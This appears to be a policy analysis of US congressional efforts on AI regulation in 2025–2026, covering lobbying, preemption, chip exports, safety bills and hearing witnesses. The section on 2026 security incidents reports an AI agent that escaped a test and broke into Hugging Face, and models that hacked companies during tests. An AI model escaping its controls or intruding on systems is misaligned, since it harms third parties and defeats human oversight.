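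On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order instead. It told the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to federal preemption efforts, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order. The tech industry welcomed the order, which gave companies part of what they wanted after they had failed twice in Congress. A study limited to congressional votes would leave this out.

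Six Democratic senators responded in March 2026 with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would block the order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026). The AI Policy Network listed a GUARDRAILS Act in its second-quarter report, presumably the same bill. If so, the network was lobbying on preemption without using the word.

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed House proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI, but still let them regulate its use. In return, it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and admit independent auditors every six months.

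Unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An AI safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that Obernolte hadn't agreed. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join his party's House leadership in January, also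 wants federal rules to be a minimum.

Preemption proposals have become less favorable to the companies while the companies' lobbying budgets have grown. The 2025 moratorium included no national safety rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act pairs preemption with audits and a federal power to suspend dangerous AI development. More lobbying would be expected to bring better terms, but the companies may have spent more because they saw the terms getting worse, and they might have faced even stricter bills without that spending.

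Anthropic gave a draft bill to a small number of congressional offices in October, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The draft would have overridden some state laws, including SB 53, California's safety law for the most advanced models. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if the model created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

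Safety advocates said Anthropic's draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than they are under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would change the preemption wording and reconsider the thresholds. A poorly funded group may have influenced a rich company's proposal within days, but the company was responding to public criticism, which requires no lobbying filing.

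The thresholds also show how hard it is to trace wording to a source. The June House draft defines catastrophic risk with the same two numbers, 50 people and $1 billion. This match does not establish that Anthropic helped write the draft, because California's SB 53 used those numbers before either federal text. Encode was one of SB 53's formal sponsors, and the accounting method it uses for its federal reports leaves out state lobbying. If Encode influenced the federal bills through SB 53, its federal spending total would not reflect that work.

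### Chip exports and Nvidia

The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, divided the industry. In the last quarter of 2025, the Alliance for Secure AI Action, FDD Action and Anthropic all reported lobbying on it. Microsoft, which spent more on lobbying that year than Nvidia, publicly supported the bill. Because the seven large companies were not all on Nvidia's side, their budgets give no clear prediction.

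Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to remove the measure from the defense bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. That December the administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. That is close to Nvidia's estimated spending on all lobbying in 2025, so the company probably spent much less on this one bill. The White House's support explains the outcome at least as well as the lobbying does, and Nvidia also had the advantage of defending existing policy.

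A year later Nvidia faced the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Together they would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, require ways to locate exported chips, and limit exports of chipmaking equipment. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to add the bills to the 2027 defense package. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

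In the first nine months of 2026, Nvidia spent nearly as much on lobbying as it is estimated to have spent in all of 2025. The AI Policy Network and Anthropic both named all three bills in their second-quarter reports.

A scandal at Nvidia is a rival explanation. Lau and colleagues report that Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and that he returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board. By their account, the scandal drew attention to chip sales to China, and Huang's return gave the export bills more momentum. Licensing records released that month showed that the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers.

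The scandal can explain why the bills advanced in November, but not why they were introduced. A House committee had already approved the AI OVERWATCH Act almost unanimously in January. Concern about China explains that vote better than concern about extinction does. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said they were meant to keep chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to track where exported chips go.

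If the bills become law, the extinction-risk groups that supported them will have their most important federal success so far. It would also be the hardest to credit to those groups, because national security groups wanted the same restrictions and members of Congress could vote for the bills without believing that AI might kill everyone.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill is a better test of concern about catastrophe. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold meant to limit it to the most advanced systems. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department's tests would cover risks including loss of human control and "scheming behavior". Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights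 (the numbers a model learns in training) on request, and could not deploy their systems without complying.

Of the six organizations compared earlier, only the AI Policy Network named this bill in its filings. Based on the spending gap, we would expect the bill to fail, and it had received no reported floor vote by early December 2026. It will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. But most bills expire, so its expiry would be almost no evidence that industry lobbying stopped it.

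Cosponsor counts are more informative. In April 2026, more than six months after its introduction, the Risk Evaluation Act had only one cosponsor, Blumenthal, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026). The GUARD Act, Hawley's bill to ban AI companions for minors, had 12. Both bills have the same lead sponsor and main Democratic partner, so Hawley's reputation can't easily explain the difference. Senators seem to have found it much easier to support a bill on children's safety than one on catastrophic risk. The Risk Evaluation Act also makes broader demands on developers, which may have put some senators off.

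The bill doesn't go as far as some extinction-risk groups want. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a ban on superintelligence that is closer to ControlAI's main request. He and Representative Greg Casar had announced it on 3 September, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says it would cover both developing and deploying such systems. No vote on it has been reported either.

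### What the 2026 security incidents changed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI agent had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. More disclosures followed in September and October, along with an Anthropic researcher's public resignation and warnings from AI executives. These events, which no advocacy group arranged, could therefore explain any rise in congressional attention after July.

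| Bill | Introduced | Main requirement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | 29 September 2025 | Energy Department testing | No reported floor vote |
| Secure AI Development Act | 21 July 2026 | Testing before deployment | No reported passage |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | Ability to shut down powerful systems | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Audits and incident reports | Trahan is rewriting it |
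| AI Emergency Button Act | By 16 September 2026 | A company-controlled "kill switch" | Blocked in the Senate |
| American AI Security Act | 10 November 2026 | National Security Agency review before deployment | In House committees |

Not every bill in the table originated as a response to the incidents. Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act on the same day OpenAI accepted responsibility, so he had probably prepared it before he knew what had happened. The FRONTIER Act developed from the June draft.

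The text of the Kill Switch Act suggests that Rep. Ted Lieu and his Republican partner, Nathaniel Moran, had been drafting it for some time before OpenAI's announcement, though the bill came only two days afterward. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers would have to report only incidents that happened outside structured testing, and only for systems offered to other people. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A bill written in response to that breach would presumably have covered it. The safety groups that endorsed the bill may have helped draft it.

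The incidents explain the later burst of attention much better. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act, nearly a year after introducing it. They argued in their letter that swarms of rogue agents had removed doubts about the harm AI could do to computer systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the Hugging Face breach when they announced a bill on tracking and controlling AI agents.

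No comparable burst of legislation had followed ControlAI's briefings. The group had reached more than 90 offices by March 2026, yet a month later the Risk Evaluation Act still had only one cosponsor. The timing therefore suggests that the incidents, rather than the briefings, were the main cause. The briefings could still have mattered if they made some offices quicker to see the incidents as a sign of something worse. The best test would be to compare how briefed offices and similar unbriefed offices reacted to the incidents.

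In 2025 Cruz led the Senate effort to stop states from regulating AI, but by September 2026 he was negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The talks stalled over disagreements about the bill, and both senators said there would be no committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

On 16 September, John Kennedy tried to advance his kill-switch bill faster by asking for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. He warned that an AI system that improved itself might escape human control. Rand Paul's objection blocked the request. Paul said Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether the rule would apply to software that doctors use for prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*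 (2026). Two weeks later, another Republican objection blocked a safety bill from Warner, Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

Neither setback is good evidence of industry influence. Unanimous consent fails if a single senator objects, and Paul's stated reasons fit his general opposition to broad federal mandates. The White House also opposed binding rules. Trump called talk of AI taking over the world a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation. The companies may have encouraged these views, but the filings can't show how much they influenced Trump, Johnson and Paul and how much the three men already believed.

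Congress did vote on a less ambitious AI issue, which was who should pay for the energy infrastructure that data centers need. The House passed a bill on this by 417 votes to 3, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The bill failed to advance in the Senate on a 57–43 vote because most Democrats considered it too weak. Voters' worries about their electricity bills gave members a strong reason to act just before an election.

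Attention to advanced AI was still growing after the election, in which Democrats won both chambers. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The poll combined AI with data centers, so it doesn't show how many voters feared losing control of AI. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help Congress respond to incidents.

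### Who testifies at hearings

Lobbying filings leave out testimony, so hearings are a separate measure of access. There is no known count of witnesses at every AI hearing in Congress from 2023 to 2026, but they can be counted for the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which held several of the best-known hearings.

The count below covers the subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on general rules for advanced AI, but not those on journalism and election deepfakes. It classifies witnesses by their main job at the time, except at the 2024 hearing, where the four witnesses spoke about their past work at AI companies or, in Helen Toner's case, on OpenAI's board.

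| Hearing | Company executives | Academics | Former insiders | Trade groups | Extinction-risk organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 July 2023 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 September 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 September 2024 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Extinction still came up at the hearings. At the first one, Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, quoted an old remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He then asked Altman about jobs. In July 2023 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warned about losing control of AI, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, focused on biological weapons. Toner told the subcommittee in 2024 that the technology could at worst lead to human extinction.

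All three witnesses at the July 2023 hearing had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk two months earlier. None of them represented the center, so a count by employer would record one company and two universities and miss that all three publicly shared the center's main concern. However, the statement may not have affected the invitations, because Bengio and Russell had been warning about AI for years and were obvious choices for the hearing.

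Thirteen witnesses before one subcommittee can't represent Congress as a whole, and this subcommittee's leaders, Blumenthal and Hawley, were unusually interested in regulating AI. Other committees cover narrower subjects. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, for example, testified to the House Financial Services Committee in December 2025 about AI in finance. He would count as an advocacy witness but not as one from an extinction-risk organization.

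A seat at a hearing isn't always a sign of favor either. When Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, senators questioned him about Nvidia's compliance with export controls, and Warren accused him of lying about what he knew of chips being diverted to China. Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman had cleared the three bills to restrict Nvidia's sales. A simple count of witnesses would still add one to the industry's total for that day.
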